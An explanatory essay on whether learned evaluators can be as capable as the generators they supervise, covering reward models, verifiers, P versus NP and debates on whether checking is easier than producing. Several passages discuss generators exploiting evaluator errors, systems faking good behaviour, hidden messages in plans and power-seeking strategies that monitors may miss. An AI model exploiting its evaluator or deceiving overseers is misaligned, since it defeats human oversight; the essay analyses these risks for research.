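# Whether a learned evaluator can be as capable as the generator it supervises

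## What is a learned evaluator, and what would it mean for it to match its generator?

A learned evaluator is a model trained to score, rank or accept the output of another model, called the generator. The generator writes answers, takes actions or proposes plans. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a model improves through trial and reward, call it the policy. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe how developers of large language models use evaluators to pick the best of several answers when a question comes in, to filter training examples, and to supply the reward during reinforcement learning.

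Some tasks need no learned evaluator, because a short program can check code against unit tests or a sum against a known answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes this kind of checking from the predictions of a learned verifier, which bring back the opacity and the openness to gaming that programmatic checks had removed. But many tasks have no answer key, so developers settle for a learned evaluator that makes mistakes. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting system as "only as reliable as the reward model itself". Generators keep improving, and researchers disagree about whether evaluators can keep up with them.

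### From samples to scores to a better generator

The simplest arrangement uses the evaluator to filter the generator's outputs and leaves the generator unchanged. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built such a filter for grade-school arithmetic. They trained a generator briefly on about 7,500 problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second language model on the marked solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the system samples 100 solutions and returns the one that the second model scores highest. This gave roughly the same improvement as making the generator 30 times larger. A known flaw is that solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning are still marked right.

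In the other common arrangement, developers use the scores to train the generator itself. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained a language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team trained a reward model, an evaluator that outputs a single number, to predict those rankings. In the last stage, the generator answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over some 31,000 requests, and the data for this stage contain no human labels because the reward model stands in for the contractors. People preferred the answers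 of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

A model takes the contractors' place because a reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to watch in full. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. A reward model learned from the answers while the agent trained against the reward model's current scores, so people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of these judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The people judging only had to recognise a backflip, not perform or define one.

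### How comparisons become a number

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a mark out of ten, so most reward models learn from comparisons. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of a person choosing answer a over answer b is a's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the step from there to the form that developers use. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, and the fraction becomes

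P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The further a's score is above b's, the more likely a person is to choose a. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.13 when the model scores the chosen answer two points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 when it scores it two points lower.

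The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A reward model's score therefore has no zero point and no pass mark. Given two wrong answers, the model will still rank one above the other. This is fine for choosing among candidates but poorly suited to deciding whether any of them is right.

### The kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | What it outputs | What it usually learns from |
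|---|---|---|
| Reward model | One number for a whole answer | Human choices between pairs of answers |
| Verifier (outcome reward model) | The probability that an answer is correct | Right-or-wrong labels on whole answers |
| Step-by-step verifier (process reward model) | A score for each step of the reasoning | Labels on single steps, from people or from automatic methods |
| LLM judge | An assessment in words, then a verdict | Often only a prompt with instructions; sometimes extra training in judging |
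| Value function | The reward still to come from a given point | The results of the generator's own attempts |

Lightman and colleagues built the best-known step-by-step verifier. Human labellers marked 800,000 steps in mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the team trained a model to predict the marks. A solution's score is the probability that every step is correct, computed as the product of the steps' probabilities, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each scores about 60%. When this verifier chose among many solutions from a fixed generator, its choice was correct on 78.2% of a set of difficult test problems, clearly better than a verifier trained only on final answers. The two verifiers were trained on different data, so that comparison alone is weak evidence for step-by-step training, but a smaller experiment with matched data also favoured it.

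Liu and colleagues' survey distinguishes labels that mean a step is correct from labels that mean it is likely to lead to a correct answer. Adding zero to both sides of an equation, for example, is correct but makes no progress. A verifier that learns to predict the likelihood of success is close to being a value function. For agents that act in the world, the second kind of label may be hard to avoid because, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out, whether a single action was correct is often unclear and has to be estimated from the eventual outcome.

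Other categories in the table also overlap. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier makes a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word), and they say it can be viewed as a value function. Lambert distinguishes the two by how they are trained. A verifier learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, while a value function learns from what the current generator does and has to adapt as the generator changes.

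An LLM judge is usually an ordinary language model with instructions. A widely used prompt asks it to compare two answers to a question, ignore their order and length, explain itself briefly, and then name the better answer or declare a tie. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) stresses that an explanation, unlike a bare number, lets a person see the grounds for a verdict. The explanation may also improve the verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge that thinks through a solution before ruling on it, and rewards the judge only for ruling correctly on the final answer. The hope is that a judge that examines the steps properly will be right more often, so the reward will improve how it checks steps without any step labels.

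Researchers have not settled whether judges that generate text outperform models that only output a score. Lambert reports that judges that generate text tend to do worse on the standard tests for reward models. Liu and colleagues find that they typically do better on some reasoning tasks when both kinds start from the same base model. These findings are compatible because the tests differ and much of what people prefer in an answer does not depend on reasoning.

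### What an imperfect judge is worth

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls both reward models and LLM judges weak verifiers, meaning models that do better than chance but still make mistakes. How much a weak verifier helps depends heavily on the generator it judges.

Suppose a generator is right on 10 of 100 answers, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge then accepts 9 of the 10 right answers and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. Its verdict is correct on 90 of the 100 answers, but half of the answers it accepts are wrong. If it accepted only 1% of wrong answers, it would accept 9 right answers and on average 0.9 wrong ones, so about 91% of the answers it accepted would be right. Accepting every right answer but still 10% of wrong ones would help much less, raising the share of accepted answers that are right from 50% to about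 53%.

In general, if the generator is right with probability g, and the judge accepts right answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f, then

share of accepted answers that are right = g·t / (g·t + (1 − g)·f).

If the original judge (t = 90%, f = 10%) is given an easier task, on which the generator is right half the time, 90% of the answers it accepts are right. On a task where the generator is right once in 100 attempts, only about 8% are. The same judge can therefore look excellent on easy work and be close to useless on hard work. An evaluator's accuracy figure means little unless we also know how often the generator was right and how the evaluator's mistakes divide between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones.

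### Senses of "as capable"

People who ask whether an evaluator can be as capable as its generator may mean any of several things, and the answer depends on which one they mean.

The simplest way for an evaluator to match its generator is in size. A reward model is normally a language model with one small added layer that turns the model's final internal state into a number, so a developer can build it from the same model as the generator. Cobbe and colleagues used the same size for both by default.

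An evaluator and a generator of the same size can use different amounts of computation on the same answer. A reward model reads the finished answer in one pass and writes no reasoning of its own, though the generator may have written pages of reasoning to produce that answer. An LLM judge can reason at length before giving a verdict, which makes it slower and more expensive.

It is harder to give an evaluator the knowledge its generator has. Paul Christiano, then working on how to keep advanced AI under control, described this difficulty in 2016 when he wrote about what Daniel Dewey had called the reward engineering problem: how to score an agent so that its best strategy is to make good decisions. He argued that even an overseer smarter than the agent, which the scoring process could consult any number of times, can fail, because the agent knows how it arrived at its action and the overseer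 may not. His example was an agent that must draw an original picture and instead adapts an existing one. The agent needs to look at only one picture to copy it, but the overseer would have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying. Arbital's *Informed oversight* makes the same point with Sudoku. An agent hands in a partly filled grid, which is valuable only if some full solution fits it. An agent that has solved the whole puzzle knows that its entries are correct, but an overseer who sees only those entries has to solve the puzzle to find out.

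Most people would take "matching the generator" to mean being as skilled at the task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases its approach on the assumption that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", where "easier" may mean less labour, fewer insights or lower computational complexity. If so, people can train agents to do what they could not do themselves. The paper names questions with a yes-or-no answer as an exception, and suggests that asking for an explanation as well restores the advantage. The assumption is about human evaluators, and a learned evaluator has this advantage only if the paper's other assumption also holds, that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough.

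Language models that write better answers also tend to be better judges. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their answers and again by their agreement with a strong reference judge, GPT-4o. The rank correlation was 0.97 on one set of requests and 0.84 on another. These figures exclude more than half of the comparisons, because GPT-4o changed its verdict on them when the two answers swapped places. The correlation does not show whether any one of these models judges as well as it writes, because it only reflects how the models rank against each other.

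Another measure of an evaluator is whether it stays accurate while a generator is trained against it. A test on a fixed set of answers doesn't measure this, because the generator that produced them wasn't learning to score well with the evaluator. A generator in training can learn to exploit the evaluator's errors, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns of step-by-step verifiers. Using the same family of judges to reward a generator and to measure its progress can hide this problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls that practice circular and recommends measuring progress with an unrelated judge, a held-back set of human verdicts, or a check that a program can run.

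People who expect evaluators to match their generators argue that a developer can pay for a judge as large as the generator, with as much time to think, and that judging is the easier job. Their opponents can accept the points about size and thinking time, but they dispute that the judge has enough skill and knowledge when the output is a plan. The judge has to work out what the plan would bring about, which seems to be the same work the planner does, and a judge able to do that would itself need to be aligned. They also doubt that a judge that is accurate on a fixed test will stay accurate on the outputs of a generator in training. Leike and colleagues' assumption doesn't settle the dispute about plans, because it concerns outcomes, and a plan that nobody has carried out doesn't have one yet.

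## Is checking an answer easier than producing one?

Much of the appeal of the belief that judging is easier than producing comes from puzzles and arithmetic. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei) notes that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check, and that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build but very little time to test. Cook (2024) gives a purer example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second, and the security of the internet depends on this difference. Cook adds that the unreliability of generative AI matters less where checking its answers takes far less effort than finding them.

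### P and NP

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes, makes this idea precise. Suppose the task is to find which of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 47, 58 and 66 add up to exactly 128. A person given the answer "23, 47 and 58" can confirm it with two additions, but finding it may mean going through all 2^6, or 64, combinations. With 60 numbers, confirming an answer takes at most 59 additions, but there are 2^60 combinations, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 36 years to try them all. Faster methods exist, but nobody has found one that avoids this kind of growth in every case.

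P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Theorists use this as a rough stand-in for "quick". NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, or certificate, that a computer can check in polynomial time. The adding-up problem is in NP, and its certificate is the list of chosen numbers. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. Most researchers believe that NP also contains problems outside P, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved or disproved it.

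A proof that P ≠ NP would show that for some problems in NP, no method finds the answer in polynomial time on every input. The adding-up problem would be one of them, because a quick method for it would give a quick method for every other problem in NP. This would be a real gap between checking and finding, but it wouldn't support several of the conclusions people draw from it.

The P ≠ NP conjecture concerns the worst inputs, so a problem could be hard in this sense and still be easy on nearly every input that comes up in practice. It also concerns how running time grows as inputs get longer, so it has no direct bearing on one neural network judging another's answers of ordinary length. Nobody has shown that factoring, Cook's example, is among the hardest problems in NP, so a fast factoring method could exist even if the conjecture is true. The conjecture also assumes a checker that makes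 no mistakes, and every learned evaluator makes some.

NP requires short evidence only for "yes" answers. If no combination of the 60 numbers adds up to the target, nobody knows of short evidence that would always prove it, and the checker may have to rule out combinations. Problems whose "no" answers have short evidence form a separate class, co-NP. Many questions people would like to put to an evaluator, such as whether code is free of security holes, resemble the "no" side of this example more than the "yes" side.

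John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a more basic objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the conjecture that P ≠ NP supports at most what he called "rather a less impressive claim", that among problems that are easy to check, checking is easier than solving.

### Programs that halt and numbers with two factors

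Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a program H existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program, D, which takes a program's text as input and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "loops". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong either way, so H can't exist.

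Several commenters thought the comparison unfair. It is easy to tell whether many individual programs halt, and a program without loops or recursive calls plainly does. Nobody can write a checker that works on all programs, but Wentworth had compared this with the task of writing just one program. A commenter argued that, for a fair comparison, the generator would have to produce every program that halts, which is also impossible.

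The same commenter thought semiprimes, numbers with exactly two prime factors, were a better example. To generate one, pick two primes, say 89 and 97, and multiply them to get 8,633. Someone given only 8,633 can check whether it is a semiprime by dividing it by the primes in order, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first that divides it evenly is 89, the twenty-fourth prime. For a 2,000-digit number this procedure would never finish in practice, but multiplying two 1,000-digit primes is still easy.

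The arithmetic is the same as in Cook's example, but checking is now the harder job because the generator keeps the factors, which the checker receives in Cook's version. If the generator supplies 89 and 97 along with 8,633, the checker only has to multiply them and quickly test that both are prime, so checking is easier again. Which job is easier here depends on who has the factors and hardly at all on who is better at arithmetic.

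Another commenter pointed out that for a fixed yes-or-no problem, checking can never be harder than solving if the checker may choose what counts as evidence, because the checker can ignore the evidence and run the solver's own method. This gives a learned evaluator a modest guarantee. If it has the generator's abilities and computing budget, it can, at worst, solve the problem again.

The guarantee fails when the generator makes choices the evaluator can't see. If the generator used N random bits to build its answer, the evaluator may have to try up to 2^N possibilities, even if it knows the generator's method perfectly. One commenter gave the example of a number made by applying a cryptographic hash function (a scrambling procedure that is easy to run forwards and very hard to reverse) to some prime. Such a number is easy to make but hard to recognise. Christiano's worry about the agent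 that copies a picture has the same structure, since the agent knows which picture it copied and the evaluator doesn't. Having the generator show its work might help, but making the evaluator as large as the generator does not.

### Sending back whatever is unclear

Wentworth's main critic in the thread accepted the halting example but doubted that it mattered. The critic compared asking for a program that halts to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches high. Anyone can meet that request with a twelve-inch pile. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the person asking can skip the question and request a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic can refuse it and ask for another.

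It is easy to write harmless HTML, the code that makes up web pages, but hard to verify that a given piece of HTML is harmless. So most sites don't accept HTML from their users. They accept a simpler format in which harmful content is much easier to rule out, though this also excludes some legitimate pages.

For a learned evaluator, the loss is the right answers it rejects. Suppose again that a generator is right on 10 of 100 answers, and that a strict judge accepts only 30% of the right answers and 0.1% of the wrong ones. By the formula given earlier, about 97% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with half for the more lenient judge. But it accepts only about three answers in every 100, so the developer has to sample many more, which is worthwhile when sampling takes little compute.

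A related reply is to demand a proof along with the answer. One commenter argued that this is what "verify" means in complexity theory, and that Wentworth's generator had failed to support its claim that the program halts. The checker can also reject any proof that is too hard to follow, so its job is easy by design. This works for mathematics but less well for ordinary software, because a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. Wentworth later argued that writing down what one wants in the language of a formal verification tool takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would still distrust the tool's assumptions.

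Wentworth's answer to the sand pile was that the checker may face an adversary, meaning a generator looking for cases that fool it. Asking again helps when a bad answer looks borderline, but an adversary would supply one that looks clearly right. The calculation above has the same weakness. It assumed that strictness lowers the rate of wrong acceptances from 10% to 0.1%, but strictness removes only the wrong answers that the judge doubts. If the remaining wrong answers look as good to the judge as right ones, a stricter judge rejects both alike.

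How often an answer looks clear but is wrong has to be measured. One participant in the 2024 discussion described below guessed that this is rare with a good reviewer, who will ask the author to explain or simplify code that is hard to follow, but admitted that reviewers still miss some bugs. That guess is based on reviewing the work of colleagues, who make honest mistakes and can be dismissed or sued for planting deliberate ones. A reviewer's record with colleagues is therefore weak evidence of how well they would check a generator that training has pushed toward whatever the reviewer accepts.

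### One flaw and every possible flaw

The critic thought that intuitions about checking come more from ordinary life than from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. Wentworth answered that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing one error carried a death sentence, he thought, almost nobody would feel competent to review papers. The critic replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

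How reliable a checker has to be depends partly on how much harm a missed fraud can do. A checker that catches a third of frauds is valuable if each fraud does limited damage and the culprit can expect to be checked again. It is much less valuable if the first fraud it misses does irreparable harm.

Secure software is hard to verify because an attacker can concentrate on one hidden hole while a defender has to watch the whole program. The critic also replied that confirming a hole is usually easy once somebody points to it, and that AI systems can do the pointing. They had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers try to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and reported that a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once shown it. They asked for a counterexample, a real vulnerability that remains hard to confirm after somebody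 has pointed it out.

Wentworth gave no example of such a vulnerability, but argued that this proves little. If such vulnerabilities existed, people would mostly fail to notice them, and would find it hard to recognise one even when shown it. He took the notorious unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that an ordinary person can fail to see a real flaw in one side's case even after the opposing lawyer points it out. Another commenter answered that jurors may instead misunderstand the legal standard or choose to ignore it, in which case their unreliability isn't evidence about whether people can confirm flaws.

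The critic's reply on missing counterexamples was more useful because it made the question measurable. Researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten, or a hundred hours to confirm, and count how many they find of each. They can also ask people to construct hard cases. In software, they can settle a dispute over a vulnerability by having someone attack the running system, even if the person judging doesn't follow the reasoning. The evidence in the thread was one person's reading of contest entries, which used tricks that human programmers had devised.

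Even if the critic is right that every flaw is easy to confirm once found, one commenter asked how much this helps. An AI system can point out flaws for people to fix until it finds no more. The developers then want to know whether the code does exactly what they want, which no single observation can confirm because it is a claim about every possible flaw. The system's failure to find more flaws supports that claim only to the extent that the system can find flaws and reports the ones it finds.

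In complexity theory terms, asking whether an answer has a flaw is like an NP question, with the flaw as its certificate, and asking whether it has no flaws is like a co-NP question. A commenter gave the example of a plan that may contain a hidden message. If there is no message, reading the plan doesn't make that easy to see. The same commenter thought that checking whether some actions are the first half of a strategy for seizing power may be harder still, closer to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly over a very long time. This class includes deciding who wins from a given position in generalised versions of many board games. The judge has to consider whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to the end of the game.

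Another participant suggested that both sides were right about different claims. It is harder to do something for all inputs than for one, and harder to find a noteworthy example than to confirm that it is noteworthy. A developer who wants an evaluator to pick the better of two answers mostly depends on the second claim, but one who wants to certify that a system is safe is in a much worse position, because they have to cover all inputs.

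### Delegation to people and to machines

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) extended the argument from algorithms to everyday delegation. He uses "delta" to mean a small difference in belief that accounts for most of the other differences between two people. His best guess was that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, and therefore expects people to be able to hand alignment work to AI systems.

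Wentworth believes the opposite, and he used the objects in his house as evidence. If he picked one at random, such as a keyboard, a chair or a refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he expected to find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have no reason to remove them. He and Christiano had once argued at length about single-hose portable air conditioners, including whether the official energy ratings for portable units could be trusted. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he added the example of a desk and screen that keep the user's neck at a slightly awkward angle. The user adjusts without thinking, the pain comes much later, and finding the cause takes some investigation.

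Commenters gave Wentworth examples of products they could check but couldn't make: they could tell that a computer is good for typing, that a water bottle holds water, and that a pepper grinder grinds pepper. One objected that Wentworth was attacking the claim that verification is *easy*, when the claim under dispute is that verification is *easier than* generation. Hidden defects in a refrigerator count against the original claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch is less work than noticing what is wrong with this one, which it obviously isn't.

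The objection is logically correct, and it shows how little we learn from comparing the difficulty of checking with that of producing. Checking a refrigerator can be a thousand times easier than making one and still take more than a buyer will do. A developer needs to know whether an evaluator is reliable enough for the decision that depends on it, and it may not be, even if evaluation is easier than generation.

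Wentworth also argued that most real tasks lie outside NP. He can't write down a formal test that a refrigerator passes if and only if it is the best one for him by his own long-term values. If an AI system gave him a proof that a refrigerator was the best, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. Or suppose that 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product, that every part has to work, and that the product fails at launch. The worker who built one connector may never learn whether it was at fault. A commenter replied that choosing the refrigerator isn't outside NP the way a very hard counting problem is, because it isn't a formal problem at all. No amount of computing would solve it until somebody specified what to compute. On this view, complexity classes are almost irrelevant to the debate. That seems right for the refrigerator, so neither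 side can use P ≠ NP or the halting problem to establish how hard it is to judge a choice that nobody has defined.

For the same person, the advantage of checking over producing can also change with the size of the task. One commenter would rather write the next step of a half-finished program than have a colleague take over and write it, but finds reviewing a whole feature much faster than building it. It is hard to tell whether the feature was the right one to build without knowing the full plan for the project, and the answer may become clear only after users have had it for some months. It is harder still to judge whether the company is heading in the right direction. Others noted that such judgments can take a long time, as with supersonic airliners and zeppelins, which looked like good ideas until companies had built them and put them on the market.

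Another critic accused Wentworth of defending the weaker claim that some properties are hard to verify while relying on the stronger claim that all the important ones are. Wentworth replied that his argument needed only one such property. If people can't survive unless a system has a certain property, and nobody can check for it, then they can't hand over the work of making the system safe, however many other properties are easy to check. His candidates were whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it will build another AI system, and whether its concepts of "human" or "dead" extend to new situations as ours do.

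Suppose a system needs 20 properties, and a developer's tests catch 99% of failures on 19 of them and none on the last. If failures on the different properties are independent, the systems that pass will fail on the last property exactly as often as untested systems. If the features that help a system pass the other tests also make the last failure more likely, the systems that pass will fail on that property more often than untested ones.

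Wentworth's critic answered that strategic deception covers many features, some of which developers can check, so they do get evidence about whether a system is dangerous. The critic added that developers can also learn how often a given training process produces deceptive systems, and stop using it. A third participant guessed that the critic saw more than a 30% chance that screening out detectable deception would be enough, and that Wentworth saw less than a 5% chance. The critic replied that they also thought the chance was pretty low, and that they hoped instead for better understanding, or for a decision to stop and change the training process. Wentworth and the critic therefore largely agreed about the danger of relying on verification, even though they disagreed about whether it is easier than generation. Their remaining difference was about what developers would do on seeing a warning.

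Christiano didn't answer in the thread. One commenter reported that he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after starting work for the US government. Some who said they knew his views denied that he thinks verification is generally easy. One said he knows, for example, that it is hard to verify whether someone you hire is good at the job. Wentworth's post is therefore weak evidence of Christiano's position.

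### Research on alignment itself

The two men had argued about this directly in 2022, in a discussion of whether AI systems could take over alignment research. Jan Leike, first author on the 2018 reward modeling paper, made the optimistic case. He holds as a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to evaluate the code because it might contain subtle bugs. If a second model points out possible bugs, a person can judge each one much more easily than they could have found it.

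Wentworth replied in 2022 with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look to a human evaluator like good proposals for aligning AI, but only some of those are actually good. Being good is a complicated requirement on top of looking good, and in a very large space each added requirement of this kind shrinks the number of candidates exponentially. So nearly all the documents that would pass the evaluator are bad.

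Another participant illustrated the idea with numbers. If 2^200 texts of a certain length are proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 of these are correct, then a text drawn at random from the promising ones is correct with probability 2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100, or about one in 10^30. More careful review helps, but perhaps not enough. If five years of study by an expert reduced the promising texts to 2^150, the chance would still be only 2^−50, or about one in 10^15. Developers would therefore need a way to select for correct proposals that doesn't depend on how the proposals look. The participant thought it plausible that they could find one, since people who care about the truth manage to write correct proposals without sampling at random from persuasive ones.

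Christiano answered that the argument applies equally to human authors. It would imply that nearly everything a person writes to look like good alignment work is persuasive but bad, which he found only partly true. He also distrusted an argument that reaches the same conclusion for any evaluator that isn't nearly perfect. He thought it more informative to imagine delegating the work to sociopathic humans. If the evaluation is short, fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing the job. If it is long and includes well-informed critics looking for flaws, he expected doing good work to rapidly become easier. Wentworth replied that human authors can inspect how they reached a proposal, and can trust that process as well as the result. An AI system's process may be so unlike ours that it is easier for the system to give a false account in human terms than to follow the process that account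 describes.

The counting argument works only if the generator chooses among the documents that pass the evaluator without favouring the good ones. Real generators don't choose evenly, because they start by imitating human writing and training then pushes them toward some kinds of document and away from others. So the argument can't show that a generator's proposals will be bad, but it does show that the evaluator's approval alone isn't enough reason to expect them to be good. Part of the reason has to come from how the generator produced them.

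In the same discussion, Leike separated a strong and a weak version of his claim. The strong version is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting good proposals by mistake matters less because more compute can generate more candidates. If this version were true, ordinary reward modeling would in principle be enough to train a first automated alignment researcher. Leike thought it was unlikely, though he was not certain it would fail for the earliest useful systems. The weak version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them, and he was fairly optimistic about how far that would go.

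In a side argument, participants tested the strong version of the claim against cryptography, a field with a long record. One had no doubt that recognising a good encryption scheme is easier than devising one. A second asked how long it had taken to learn what a good scheme looks like. They guessed that designing AES, a widely used standard, took perhaps 10% as much effort as discovering the attacks that any design must resist. Even now nobody can prove that AES is secure. On this account, most of the work was in learning to evaluate schemes, and producing one was comparatively easy after that. The second participant added that philosophy may be a better comparison for alignment than cryptography, because informal arguments with hidden flaws have often convinced people in philosophy.

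Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, described a hypothetical case in which judges can't check the answers they reward. In 2020, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk, wants an AI system that will honestly say whether the foundation's expectation of human-level AI around 2050 rests on groundless thinking. The developers may train the system only on the foundation's own writing. Whenever the foundation holds an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to somebody who says that the risk is even smaller than the foundation believes. Yudkowsky asked how those verdicts would produce a system with better opinions than the judges. He granted that machine learning can turn the ability to check solutions into the ability to produce them, but argued that a system trained on these judges' approval will find and exploit the flaws in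 their judgement. He said that MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, would face the same problem.

The person he was challenging agreed that training models to say what people want to hear won't work, and proposed a chain. An AI system that faithfully simulates an expert working for three months builds one that simulates six months of the expert's work, which builds one for twelve months, and so on. Each system has to judge only a small extension of itself. One objection was that some work can't be divided among many short-lived copies, because each step depends on the one before. A more serious objection was that the first system might already be faking its good behaviour. If developers trained against whatever sign gave it away, they wouldn't know whether they had removed the deception or only the sign. The proposer accepted that preventing such deception is most of the problem that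 people have to solve. With the chain, people would no longer have to judge whether an argument about alignment is sound, but they would have to judge whether a system is deceiving them, which is on Wentworth's list of properties that are hard to check.

Some alignment research is harder to judge than the rest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes research that experiments can test from conceptual research, where the evaluator has to rely much more on the argument itself. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) lists several areas where he says researchers have made progress measurable. One measure is how much of the gap a training method closes between a weak supervisor's performance and a strong model's full ability. Another is automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke a second into bad behaviour and a third judges the result. In other areas, Leike suggests,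 researchers could write a marking scheme, let models optimise against it, and revise it until it is hard to exploit.

The same post reports much less success where no such measure exists. Leike, who works at Anthropic, writes that his team spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks" without making much progress, and isn't sure why. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has correct labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods have nothing to improve. Automated alignment research is also a fuzzy task, but he doesn't think this is decisive, because developers only have to build a system that is about as good at alignment research as they are and trustworthy enough to do the rest, rather than align a superintelligence directly. He argues that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing because the subject is their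 own field. He says this stops being true for systems whose actions people no longer understand, and that supervising those systems is an unsolved problem.

That argument depends on the first automated researchers making mistakes that human experts would notice. A reader's comment under the post gives a reason to doubt that they would. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, whereas a field that runs on copies of one model, or on a few closely related models, would tend to make the same mistake everywhere at once. The experts also couldn't check only the parts that call for judgement, because the whole job does, including how to organise the code, what to plot, and which pattern is interesting enough to mention. Leike proposes to make up for weak research taste by letting models try many things, filtering the findings, and having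 models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication removes errors that arise by chance in one run, but not errors that every copy of the model makes.

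## Does an evaluator have to be as large as the generator?

An evaluator can be as large as its generator, because a reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer produces a single number instead of a score for every token in the vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes this as the standard design, and its sample code starts from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The final internal state of a model that size is a list of roughly 4,000 numbers, so the new layer needs only about 4,000 weights, and all the others come from the language model.

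Cobbe and colleagues changed the model even less. They kept its output layer, reserved one vocabulary token for the verdict, and added two parameters that shift and rescale the model's score for that token. They built verifiers this way with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a verifier as large as the largest GPT-3 already existed in 2021. Developers have made very different choices about whether a verifier that size is worth its cost.

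### The sizes developers have chosen

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained generators with up to 175 billion parameters but used reward models with only 6 billion. In early tests, generators trained with these smaller reward models were just as good as those trained with 175-billion-parameter ones. The smaller models also needed much less computation. Training the larger reward models could be unstable, which was a problem because the value function for the last stage of training starts as a copy of the reward model.

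Meta's team took another approach for Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. According to *Llama 2* (2023), they started the reward models from saved copies of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. If the chat model has learned when a town was founded but the reward model hasn't, the reward model can't distinguish the real date from an invented one. It may then give a confident invention the higher score, and training would teach the chat model to invent facts. A shared starting point reduces this risk, but the reward model still has no record of how the chat model arrived at a particular answer. The overseer in Christiano's example of the copied picture lacked the same kind of record.

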